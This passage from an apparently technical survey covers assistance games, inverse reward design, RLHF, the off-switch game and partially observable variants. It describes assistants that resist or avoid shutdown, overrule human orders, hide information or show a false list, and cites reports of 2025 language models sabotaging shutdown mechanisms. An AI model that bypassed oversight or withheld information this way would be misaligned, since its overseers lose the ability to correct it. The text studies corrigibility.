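| Prime with helper | 3.98 | 9.29 |

The programs had trained together, so they could settle on what standing still would mean. A person who stands still may simply be thinking.

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained agents on a series of tasks, and the agents learned to share information, seek it and answer questions. An agent trained this way could also learn from a human user during a task, without a reward function or demonstrations. The human and agent together did significantly better than the human alone.

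A helper can learn from the human's decisions even if it only gives advice. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes an assistant that makes recommendations and leaves the decision to the person. In simulations, it significantly outperformed systems that first elicited the reward function and then took over the decisions. It also did better when it inferred and allowed for the simulated person's biases, which the designers had chosen.

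Shah's doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, starts from the observation that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a robot can infer some of their preferences from a room even when nobody is there. If a fragile vase is still standing on a table in a busy room, its owner probably wants it unbroken. This evidence is especially useful for preferences that people forget to mention, but it has a "status quo bias". A robot that relied on it alone would want to leave everything as it found it, including dirty dishes. Shah therefore puts the robot in a model where it must maximise a reward that only the human knows. The robot's inferences from the room become its starting belief, which it can update as it interacts with the human.

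### A stated reward is evidence too

A designer who writes down a reward function also provides evidence about what she wants. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues propose that a robot should interpret the stated reward in light of the environment she had in mind when she wrote it. They assume that the designer is likelier to state a reward if it would lead to good behaviour there:

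P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · J)

where J is how much true reward a robot would earn in that environment by optimising the stated one.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives an example in which Alice wants a robot to reach a pot of gold and prefer dirt paths on the way. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function leaves it out, and a robot that takes the function literally will drive through lava if that route is shorter. Under inverse reward design, the robot takes into account that the environment Alice had in mind contained no lava. Her reward function would have worked equally well there whether lava was harmless or disastrous, so the omission isn't evidence about lava, and the robot keeps its prior belief about it.

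A robot that is uncertain about the reward can still walk into the lava. Suppose its belief gives equal probability to lava being worth −10, 0 or +10, and the shortcut through it saves 1. On average lava is worth 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. The robot in the 2017 paper avoids the lava because it plans cautiously, giving weight to the worst of the rewards it considers possible. It would also avoid the lava if it started out believing that unfamiliar terrain is usually bad, or if it could ask Alice.

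Hadfield-Menell told Filan that he considers inverse reward design an example of an assistance game. It also fits Shah and colleagues' definition of reward learning, since the designer gives information once, before the robot acts.

But designers usually revise a reward function repeatedly, while AI systems treat it as fixed, as Dragan and He (2020) point out in *Assistive Robust Reward Design*. The designer of a self-driving car might set weights for lane position, obstacles and speed, test the car, then change the weights and test again. A system that treated each version as final would act on a draft as if it fully described what she wants.

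Jeon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to other kinds of feedback. They treat demonstrations, comparisons, physical pushes and switching the robot off as choices that reveal something about the reward. The Boltzmann formula covers all of them, and only the set of options changes. Someone who compares two videos chooses between two behaviours, and someone who pushes a robot's arm away from a glass chooses the new motion over the one the robot was about to make.

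A shared formula lets the robot combine different kinds of evidence. Suppose it starts at even odds on whether its owner cares more about safety or speed. Shown videos of two motions, she prefers the slower, safer one, whose reward is 1 higher than the other's if she cares more about safety and 1 lower if she cares more about speed. She later pushes the arm onto a safer path, whose reward is likewise 2 higher or 2 lower than the original path's. With β = 1, the comparison multiplies the odds of "safety" by e¹ and the push multiplies them by e², so the odds become e³, or about 20 to 1. The robot is then about 95% sure she cares more about safety.

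### The comparison with RLHF

RLHF follows the two-phase pattern on a large scale, since developers first fit the reward model and then train the assistant on it. When a user starts a conversation, most of the evidence about the reward has already come from other people.

| | RLHF with ratings of single replies | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | A high score from the reward model | The user's own reward, which the assistant never sees |
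| When people supply evidence | Mostly before the user arrives | Throughout the interaction |
| Uncertainty about the reward | Usually none, since there is one fitted model | A belief that changes with each thing the user does |
| What a clarifying question earns | The rating of the question itself | The value of better actions later, minus the cost of asking |

*AssistanceZero* (2025), which develops a method for solving larger assistance games, lists several drawbacks of RLHF. An assistant can fool raters, so training can reward deception, especially when raters see little of what it did. Training also gives the assistant no reason to stay uncertain about the user's goal. And when raters score one reply at a time, the assistant has little incentive to ask for clarification. Autocomplete tools have a related problem because they predict the user's next action, when a complementary action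 might be more useful.

The last problem with RLHF depends on what the raters score. Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a reply scores 10 if it fits the intended meaning and 0 if it doesn't. Answering immediately with the likelier meaning then scores 6 on average. A clarifying question doesn't yet help the user, so a rater who sees only that reply might give it 3, and training on single replies would favour the guess. Training on scores for the whole conversation restores the incentive to ask, because the assistant can use the user's answer to reply correctly, which scores 9 if one point is deducted for the question.

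Someone has to play the user in those longer conversations. The developer can collect requests beforehand when training on single replies, but in a conversation, the user's next message depends on the assistant's last one. The developer has to either pay people to talk to the assistant during training or build a simulated user, and a simulated user again requires a model of human behaviour. The objective is also still a rating, so a conversation that leaves the rater wrongly satisfied scores as well as one that helped.

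A language model trained with RLHF may still adapt to the person it is talking to. If a user says she is allergic to nuts, the model can use that in its next recipe even though the reward model stays the same. On TalkRL, Shah distinguishes between how developers train a system and what the system does once trained. Human feedback can produce a system that behaves like the assistant in an assistance game, or one that settles on a reward and pursues it. His paper is about which of these behaviours is better and leaves the choice of training method open. But a developer who trains on feedback sees only the system's behaviour, and good behaviour on the training examples doesn't show which kind of system it is.

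### Reasons to keep the two steps apart

Developers can test a separate reward model on chosen cases before any assistant has acted on it. If it scores a rude answer above a polite one, they know which part to repair. They can also use it to train several assistants. A single module mixes the estimate of what the person wants with the plan for getting it, so a bad action could come from either.

Learning the reward first also scales better. People can make comparisons once, and a computer can then use the resulting reward model millions of times. Training an assistant by interaction requires a human, or a stand-in for one, in every practice round. Shah told TalkRL that the biggest practical difficulty in training agents to work with people is that nobody can put a real person through a million episodes. Researchers usually use simulated partners instead, but these are less varied than people,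 who also change as they learn the task.

The joint problem is also harder to compute. An ideal assistant has to keep a probability for every reward function the human might have and update every probability whenever she acts. If θ consists of ten weights with ten possible values each, the assistant has to track 10 billion combinations, whereas a typical reward model stores a single estimate. *AssistanceZero* gives the difficulty of planning under reward uncertainty as a reason developers have made little use of assistance games.

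Both approaches depend on a model of the human, but the assistant's model has to cover more. A system that learns a reward from comparisons only has to model how people choose between two options. The assistant needs a model of the human's policy, π_H, for the whole task, including how she answers questions and reacts to help. If that model is wrong, the assistant is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as the reward learner.

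Shah concedes much of this. He told TalkRL that the paper assumes optimal agents and examines whether optimal behaviour is what people want, leaving aside how to get it in practice. He also accepts that reward learning can handle uncertainty, because a system can keep a distribution over rewards and plan for the average, the worst case or something in between. When all the evidence arrives before the work starts and nobody is around afterwards, the equivalence means reward learning does as well as the assistance game.

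If reward learning is separate from acting, even a better reward model won't let a robot plan around an answer it will get at six o'clock. The acting module plans as if no more evidence will arrive, so it has to choose a filling or do nothing. Shah still thinks AI systems should reason in the way the assistance model suggests, and he said he would keep arguing for this at DeepMind. But he didn't plan to do more technical research on it, and he thought devising algorithms to optimise the paper's equations directly was a less valuable use of his time.

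## When the assistant lets the human switch it off

An off switch is the simplest way for a person to correct a machine, but it works only if the machine doesn't disable it. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable the switch, even without an instinct for self-preservation, because it cannot reach the objective once it is off. In Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to work out when an assistant would rather keep the switch working.

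### Act, stop or defer

The assistant is considering a single action, such as clearing out the fridge. U is the value of that action to the human. She knows U, while the assistant only has a belief about it. The assistant moves first and has three options:

- It can act straight away, which brings both players U.
- It can switch itself off, which brings both players 0.
- It can defer, by telling the human what it plans to do and waiting. She then either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

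A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring to her yields the larger of U and 0. The expected value of deferring is E[max(U, 0)], while the best the assistant can expect without her is max(E[U], 0). Deferring is never worse on average, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0.

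Suppose the assistant believes that clearing out the fridge is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, because the human may be saving the leftovers. Then

- acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2,
- switching itself off is worth 0, and
- deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring adds 4 points because the human prevents the bad outcome and still allows the good one. Her decision is valuable in the same way as an answer to a question, because the assistant learns from it whether U is positive or negative. The designer doesn't have to add a reward for obedience.

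Theorem 1 of the paper states the general result that the assistant never loses by deferring to a rational human. The assistant gains whenever it gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, and it gains nothing if it is certain either way.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability ε. She stops a good action or allows a bad one equally often, so deferring is worth

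0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 10 × ε = 6 − 10ε

At ε = 0.4 this equals 2, the value of acting without her. Above 0.4, the assistant does better by bypassing the switch. Because the possible gain and loss are the same size here, the assistant defers as long as the human's chance of being wrong is below 40%, the chance that its own best guess is wrong.

An assistant that is certain of U will therefore defer only to a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car can be fairly sure that it should drive there safely, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

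They also derive a formula for the gain from deferring when the assistant's belief is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U. A correction is a decision that overrides the assistant's best guess. The first term is the benefit of corrections that depend on U, and it grows with the assistant's uncertainty. The last term is the average loss from corrections if they came at random, as when lightning cuts the power.

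The following figures show how much the uncertainty matters. In each row the assistant expects the action to be worth 2, as in the fridge example, but its belief has a different spread.

| Standard deviation of the belief | Gain from deferring if the human never errs | Error rate at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.07 | 38% |
| 5 | 1.15 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.17 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.4% |

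These error rates do not depend on U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use the Boltzmann formula, under which the human makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. They find the same trade-off between the assistant's uncertainty and the human's mistakes.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of error, and proves that the assistant's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli and colleagues object that it is unrealistic to represent an irrational human as someone who minimises her own utility, as this version does. In their own version, the human is rational within her cognitive limits and the assistant learns her utility from her choices. They prove that the assistant will stay under such a human's supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility, which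 a standard neural network that outputs a single estimate doesn't do.

An assistant that is too confident is hard to correct, but a designer who makes it too uncertain for the sake of safety makes it less effective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider an assistant that gets a noisy estimate of what each customer wants. If the designer programs it to treat these estimates as less reliable than they are, it will defer more readily but make less use of them when choosing which action to propose. In their calculations, the assistant was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

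### Which premises carry the result

Small changes to the fridge example show what the argument depends on. All values are expected rewards according to the assistant's own belief.

| Change to the example | Best option without the human | Deferring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 |
| The human decides by tossing a coin | 2 | 1 |
| Consulting the human costs 5 | 2 | 1 |
| The assistant is certain that U = 10, and the human errs 1% of the time | 10 | 9.9 |
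| The assistant can find out U by itself for free, and the human errs 1% of the time | 6 | 5.9 |

Deferring is the assistant's better choice only when the human's decision provides information that the assistant lacks and cannot get more easily elsewhere. The assistant must also interpret that decision correctly. The literal assistant described by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac can fail to do this, and its belief in the true goal can stay low whatever the human does. Finally, the human and the assistant must have the same observations, because private observations can change the assistant's incentive to defer.

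The fourth row is the most worrying, because the calculation uses the assistant's belief, which may be wrong. If the true probability of a good outcome is still 0.6, an assistant that is certain of success will bypass the switch because it expects to gain 0.1, leaving the human 3.9 worse off on average.

### Obedience when the assistant keeps learning

The off-switch game takes the assistant's uncertainty as given and ends after one decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an assistant that learns over many rounds. In each round the human orders an action, and the assistant decides whether to carry it out. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and only the human knows the weights.

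"Should Robots be Obedient?" compares an assistant that always obeys with one that estimates the weights in the human's reward function from all the orders so far and takes the best action under that estimate. If its model of the human is correct, an assistant that acts on the mean of its belief never gets less reward on average than the obedient one. It obeys every order from a perfectly rational human, but it can do better by disobeying when the human makes mistakes.

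If the assistant's estimate converges to the true weights, it eventually obeys only the orders that are best for the human. It gains more from this if she makes more mistakes, although her mistakes also slow its learning. The assistant would then obey an order to shut down only if it estimated that shutting down was best, which is good for her as long as the estimate is right.

Milli and colleagues simulated the game with ten possible actions, ten features and random weights. Their assistant used the maximum-likelihood estimate of the weights, which is the set of weights that makes the observed orders most probable. As predicted, it earned more reward than an obedient assistant and became less obedient over time.

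This estimation method has two advantages when the assistant is new. An assistant that uses it follows the human's first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best one, whereas an assistant that acts on the mean of its belief can let its prior override the order. It also takes the same actions even if the designer has misjudged how often the human makes mistakes.

The assistant did badly when its model left out features that the human cared about. Suppose an assistant judges dishes only by taste and speed, and three dishes score as follows:

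| | Taste | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Curry | 1 | 1 |
| Soup | 0 | 0 |
| Stew | −1 | −1 |

The human orders soup because it is the only dish without nuts. No weights on taste and speed can make soup better than both curry and stew. Curry is best if the weights add up to a positive number, and stew is best if they add up to a negative number. The assistant will therefore overrule her, however often she repeats the order.

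In the simulations, an assistant with missing features obeyed less than it should have and could earn less reward than one that always obeyed. An assistant with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the right model, but still eventually reached the highest possible reward. Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of too many features.

They also propose a check for missing features. The assistant obeys for the first ten rounds. In each round, it estimates the human's preferences from that order alone and tests whether the estimate would lead it to choose the same action. With the right features, the two should nearly always match. If they don't, the assistant keeps obeying permanently. In the simulations, the check raised rewards when features were missing and did no harm when none were missing.

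### A reward function with the wrong sign

The assistant with missing features still has the right reward formula for the rest. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the formula itself contains a programming error.

In his game, θ is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The assistant can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. In 90% of cases the designers program this formula correctly. In the other 10%, a sign error makes the assistant value the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. The assistant treats its formula as correct in both cases.

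The faulty assistant prefers the risky action under both values of θ, so learning about θ cannot change its choice. The error and θ = 1 occur together in 5% of cases, and in those cases the human loses 50. These losses alone lower the expected reward by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the expected total cannot be positive whatever the human does.

Carey then gives the human a way to order a shutdown, worth 0, before the harm occurs. By the assistant's formula, shutting down is worse than carrying on for every possible θ. In the terms of the off-switch game, it gives no probability to U being negative, so it sees nothing to gain from her veto. He goes on to try several repairs:

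| Design | What the faulty assistant does | Highest reward the human can expect |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant chooses whether to follow the shutdown order | Ignores the order | Negative |
| Hard-coded shutdown | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded shutdown, with a way to avoid the button | Avoids the button | Negative |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does an assistant without the error | 0 |
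| The same, with a reward for shutting down equal to what it would lose, if avoiding the button costs a little | Shuts down | Positive |
| The same, if avoiding the button brings a small gain | Avoids the button | Negative |

The 0.9 comes from a policy in which the human first orders the safe action, then orders a shutdown if the assistant disobeys. This policy scores 1 in the 90% of cases without an error and 0 in the rest. The last two rows use *utility indifference*, which gives the assistant exactly as much utility for shutting down as it would have expected otherwise. The result then depends on small details. For example, an assistant that could reuse the button's parts would have a slight reason to avoid or dismantle the button.

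These results don't contradict the theorems about deferring, which assume that the assistant has the correct belief about θ and the correct reward formula. Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same failure. His games are small and built to produce the failure, so they don't show how often such errors would occur in practice. But a guarantee that holds only when everything else is right is of little use for an off switch, which is meant for when something else has gone wrong.

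Carey also shows how the check for missing features can fail. Suppose the human always orders the better of two actions, but a bug makes the assistant treat them as one action and always perform the worse one. The assistant will predict her orders perfectly, pass the check, and then do the wrong thing indefinitely. He suggests a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that can override the rest of the system. The assistant would need a slight incentive to keep the module, even when its reward formula or prior is wrong. He thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game.

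### Fully updated deference

Even a suitably uncertain assistant becomes less uncertain as it learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that uncertainty therefore cannot be a lasting reason to accept shutdown. His objection is known as the problem of *fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an example and quotes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley.

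In the example, an assistant believes that humans want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch. The assistant concludes that blue paperclips were wrong, which leaves two equally likely possibilities. If the right product is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, guessing between them has an expected value of 5. If the assistant accepts shutdown, the humans will pursue what they want. If it values the likely result of that at 7, it should let them switch it off, because 7 is more than 5.

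But the assistant can also resist shutdown, find out whether the humans prefer red paperclips or yellow staples, and then make the right product. If resisting and finding out lowers the payoff by 1, this option is worth 9. The assistant will accept shutdown only if it expects the humans to do better, by the assistant's own standard, than it could do after learning everything it can.

In the example, the humans don't want the world filled with office supplies of any colour. The assistant's list of possibilities leaves out what they do want, so more evidence only makes it more confident in a wrong answer. The problem can appear before the assistant finishes learning, because an assistant that can foresee what it will be able to learn already has a reason to stay switched on and learn it.

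The designers cannot solve this by making the uncertainty permanent. If nothing the humans did could show which theory was right, pressing the off switch would not show it either, and the assistant would have no reason to treat the press as a correction.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem in the off-switch paper. In their game, the human's decision is the only source of information about U. If there were other sources, the assistant might disable the switch, gather information from them and then decide whether to act.

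Russell made three main objections to the argument. One was that the claim that nobody knows how to build such an assistant applied only to deep learning systems, and that future AI might combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program.

He also rejected the charge that learning preferences only moves the difficulty from writing down the right values to writing down the right rule for learning them. Someone who can't calculate the square root of a trillion-digit number in their head can still write an algorithm for square roots and prove it correct, and he sees a rule for learning preferences as the same kind of progress. Yudkowsky agreed that this was progress towards an AI that could safely act on its own, but said it was no progress on shutdown, because an assistant with a bad learning rule would still pursue whatever the rule led it to.

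Russell maintained that the assistant would still accept shutdown, for the reasons in the original paper. He thought the proposal was hard to understand without Bayesian reasoning, in which the assistant starts from a weak prior and converges gradually. A weak prior does help, because the human's veto remains valuable as long as the assistant gives some probability to its plans being harmful, and with a weak prior it will continue to do so.

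Whether this answers Yudkowsky depends on whether the assistant's prior includes what the human really wants. If it does, and the assistant also models her behaviour correctly, the assistant should become reluctant to defer only once it knows what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the switch is still useful even then, because she may know a fact about the world that makes the assistant's plan disastrous. If the prior leaves out what she wants, a gradual start only delays the conflict. Carey doubts that designers can rule this out, because the assistant would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable.

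### Deference as a separate priority

Recent proposals make deference a separate priority, which the assistant keeps even when it is certain. Experiments with language models in 2025 gave researchers a practical reason to look for such methods. Benavoli and colleagues report that models including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than when it was in the user's message. These models were not playing an assistance game, so the experiments don't test the off-switch theorem.

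Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions *lexical priority*. The assistant first compares its options by whether they comply with the instruction, and considers the task only when choosing among those that comply. No amount of task reward can then justify evading a shutdown. The assistant's preference between being on and off must also depend on what the human has said, since it would be useless if it always preferred to be off and would resist shutdown if it always preferred to be on.

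*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a similar ordering to meet five requirements for corrigibility that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. The agent must shut down when asked, not prevent people from pressing the shutdown button, not cause them to press it, build only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise do its task. Nayebi gives the agent separate scores for deferring, keeping the button usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task, in that order of priority.

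The assistant multiplies each of the five scores by a weight and adds the results. The weights are far enough apart that higher priorities outweigh lower ones. Ignoring the middle three scores, suppose the task score ranges from −10 to 10 and has a weight of 1. Deferring scores +1, acting without permission scores −1, and this score has a weight of 11. Acting without permission then loses 22 points compared with deferring, and the task score can make up at most 20. So even an assistant that is certain its plan is worth 10 will wait for the human's decision.

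The assistant would also wait for the toddler's decision, because it now defers regardless of how good the human's judgement is. Nayebi proves that accepting correction doesn't by itself make an assistant beneficial. To guarantee that people are no worse off on average, he assumes that shutting down is not harmful on average and that the human always stops the assistant when she should expect its action to do worse than a shutdown.

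The assistant would have to learn these scores from data, so they would contain errors. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the probability of a safety failure is at most

(planning error + 4 × scoring error) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

where the three Δs are safety margins that the designer sets through the weights. With margins of 10 and errors of 0.02 each, the limit is 3%. But the scoring error is the largest error in any situation, and developers can measure errors only in the situations they test.

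The proof for tasks with many steps needs a much stronger condition. Each margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the four safety weights and the largest possible weighted task score. One of the margins is always smaller than the weight on avoiding irreversible effects. That weight is less than a quarter of the sum, because the other three safety weights are larger. The condition can therefore hold only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9, so the theorem does not cover an assistant that plans far ahead. With γ below 1/9, an assistant values a reward two steps away at less than 1.3% of the same reward now.

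## When the human cannot see everything that happens

In the games so far, both players saw the whole world and only θ was hidden, but few real assistants work like this. An assistant that searches the web reads many pages and shows the user a summary, and the user knows things about her own computer or kitchen that the assistant cannot look up. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) find that an assistant that shares the human's goals would sometimes keep information from her.

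### What each player observes

A partially observable assistance game adds a set of possible observations for each player, and a probability

O(o_H, o_R | s′, a_H, a_R)

that the human observes o_H and the assistant observes o_R after they take actions a_H and a_R and the world moves to state s′. An action can therefore change what the other player sees as well as the world itself. Each player chooses actions using only their own past actions and observations, and the human also knows θ.

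In the original game, the assistant could base its choices on the world state and its belief about θ. When observations are partial, it may not know the state, and it also has to consider what the human has seen, because that affects what she will do. The human may not know the state either, and she has to consider what the assistant has seen, so she needs to learn about the world as well as convey what she wants. Finding the best policy pair is therefore as hard as solving a general Dec-POMDP, unless the players can share everything they observe.

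### What counts as interference

An action *interferes* with the human's observations if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but gave her a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if she could produce the second from the first without knowing anything else. For example, a full list of files is more informative than a list of the five newest, because she could produce the short list from the full one but not the other way round.

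By this definition, an assistant can also interfere by not acting. If it knows that a door is locked and the human doesn't, trying the handle in front of her would only show her that the door is locked, so not trying it counts as interference.

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still have calibrated beliefs, meaning that things she considers 70% likely are true 70% of the time. Interference makes her less certain but does not mislead her on average, although it can mislead her on average if she is wrong about the policy.

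### When the best assistant hides something

In one example, an assistant tries to install software on a remote machine, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. The machine's log would show her whether the installation worked, but it is off by default. Without the log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns the log on first, she runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns it on even though this reveals its own errors.

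Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant has no private information, some optimal policy pair includes no interfering actions. The human knows everything the assistant knows, so she can work out what it would have hidden and ignore it herself.

She can't do this when the assistant knows something she doesn't. In another example, a human wants to install one of ten versions of CUDA, a software package for running programs on graphics processors. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software, but not which are available. She asks for a list of the available versions, and the assistant can hide any of them. She then picks a version from the list, which is worth 1 if it is available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

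Suppose versions 3, 5 and 8 are available, and versions 2, 5 and 9 are compatible. If the human sees the full list of available versions, she has a one-in-three chance of picking the right one. If the assistant hides every incompatible version, she sees only version 5. When all cases in which at least one available version is compatible are equally likely, she succeeds about 53% of the time with the full list and every time with the filtered one.

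Every optimal policy pair in this game involves hiding something, because an assistant that always shows the full list tells her nothing about compatibility. She doesn't need to know about the filter, since she can pick any version on the list she sees.

### Why this doesn't contradict the value of information

More information never lowers the expected reward of someone who decides alone, since they can always ignore it. The CUDA example seems to violate this standard theorem. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by looking at the assistant's whole policy instead of one action.

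If the human knows only that the assistant hid version 3, she has lost information. But if she knows that the assistant hides exactly the incompatible versions, she can infer that every version on the list is compatible, which she couldn't infer from the full list. Each act of hiding is interference, but the policy as a whole is not. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere. If a more informative policy with the same effects existed, the assistant could switch to it, and the human could ignore the extra detail without losing any reward.

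The assistant also doesn't need to hide versions if it can freely tell her which are compatible. The theorem for this case assumes that she can receive and understand everything the assistant knows. In practice, messages take time to read and people misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter even for assistants that can send text.

### Hiding something as a way of asking

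The assistant may also need information from the human. Suppose she has to choose between two computers for a job. A computer may use graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs may be from Intel or AMD. She cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about Intel versus AMD. Later, the assistant must choose between a GPU and a CPU machine for her, and the right choice will be worth 10.

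Today both machines have CPUs, one from each maker, and her favourite is worth 1. If she simply picks it, the assistant learns nothing about the preference that will matter later. But it can make one of the machines look like a GPU machine and see which she takes. If all her possible preferences are equally likely, the expected rewards are:

| | Today | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True list, she picks her favourite | 1 | 5 | 6 |
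| False list, she picks what looks best | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| True list, she uses her pick as a code for "GPU" or "CPU" | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| True list, she can also send a message | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The code does as well as the false list, so interference isn't strictly necessary. But the code works only if the two have agreed that, say, the first machine means "GPU", and if she ignores which machine she wants today. If she is short-sighted and just picks the best immediate option, the assistant's best response is to interfere, and in this case both the single action and the whole policy interfere.

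Messages from the assistant alone don't remove this motive, because the human has the information the assistant lacks. Emmons and colleagues prove that free messages in both directions remove it, even if she takes what she sees at face value. A simple question would be enough for one decision, but they have in mind assistants that make many decisions, and constant questions would burden her.

This example is harder to defend than the filtered list. The list includes a GPU machine that doesn't exist, so the human will have a false belief if she takes it at face value. Knowing the assistant's policy would protect her, but people who take lists at face value usually don't know the policy.

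### Less information for a human who makes mistakes

Emmons and colleagues find a third motive for the assistant to withhold information, which arises when the human is Boltzmann-rational. In their example, she chooses between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a summary shows only which is better. With the summary, she compares an average of 4 with 0. At β = 1, she chooses correctly 98% of the time and earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, she almost never errs when the better setting is worth 7, but she errs 27% of the time when it is worth 1. Her average is then 3.86, so the assistant should give her the summary.

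The result reverses for a human who makes many more mistakes. At β = 0.2, she earns 2.76 with the summary and 3.08 with the manual, because knowing that 7 is at stake makes her more careful. Both results rely on the Boltzmann formula, in which errors depend only on the difference in value. The calculation does not include the manual's length, which is the usual reason for preferring a summary.

### How much to hide

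To measure the trade-off, Emmons and colleagues simulated a game with five products. Each product has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The human sees the first quality of every product, and the assistant sees the second quality of some of them. The assistant can hide products, and the human then chooses among the rest by the quality she can see. Hiding a product with a poor second quality prevents her from choosing it, but its first quality may be high enough to make it a good choice anyway.

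When the assistant sees the second quality of two products and hides those that look worst to it, the average rewards at the two extremes of human reliability follow from the rules:

| Products hidden | Human picks at random | Human always picks the best she can see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

If she picks at random, the assistant should hide all but one product, which amounts to choosing for her. If she picks perfectly, it should hide just one. Simulations with 30,000 trials per setting showed the same pattern between these extremes. They also showed that an assistant with no private information should hide nothing, and that it gains more from hiding products the more private information it has. The game models the human with a formula and gives the assistant no way to tell her what it knows, so the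 results don't show how much a real assistant should leave out.

### An off switch with private information

In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an assistant never loses by deferring to a rational human, because she knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each player private observations and keeps the other rules, so waiting for her decision still carries no penalty in itself.

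In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code for the job that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
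| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. If she has version 1.0, the average value of running the code is −1, so she stops it. If she has version 2.0, the average is +2, so she allows it. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant does better if it runs the code for 1.0 without asking and waits only when it has the code for 2.0, while the human keeps the same rule. The code for 1.0 then always runs, for +3 or −1, and the code for 2.0 runs only on version 2.0, for +5. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other policy pair does as well. So the best assistant bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time. It does this because her rule is right for the code for 2.0 but exactly wrong for the code for 1.0, and waiting can't show her which code it has. If the assistant could tell her, it could always wait, and the expected payoff would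 be 2.

Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always wait for the human in optimal play if its observations tell it nothing about the situation that the human doesn't already know. If the human's observations add nothing to the assistant's, it never needs to wait. Giving the human more information can make the assistant wait less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits if the human can see only the first digit of her version number, and the payoff is 1. If she can see the full number, the best payoff rises to 4/3, but to achieve it the assistant runs one of its two types of code without asking. Giving the assistant less information can also make it wait less.

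### When a few messages reduce deference

Limited communication can have the same effect. Suppose the assistant observes X, Y or Z and the human observes 1, 2, 3 or 4, with all combinations equally likely. Taking the action is worth:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
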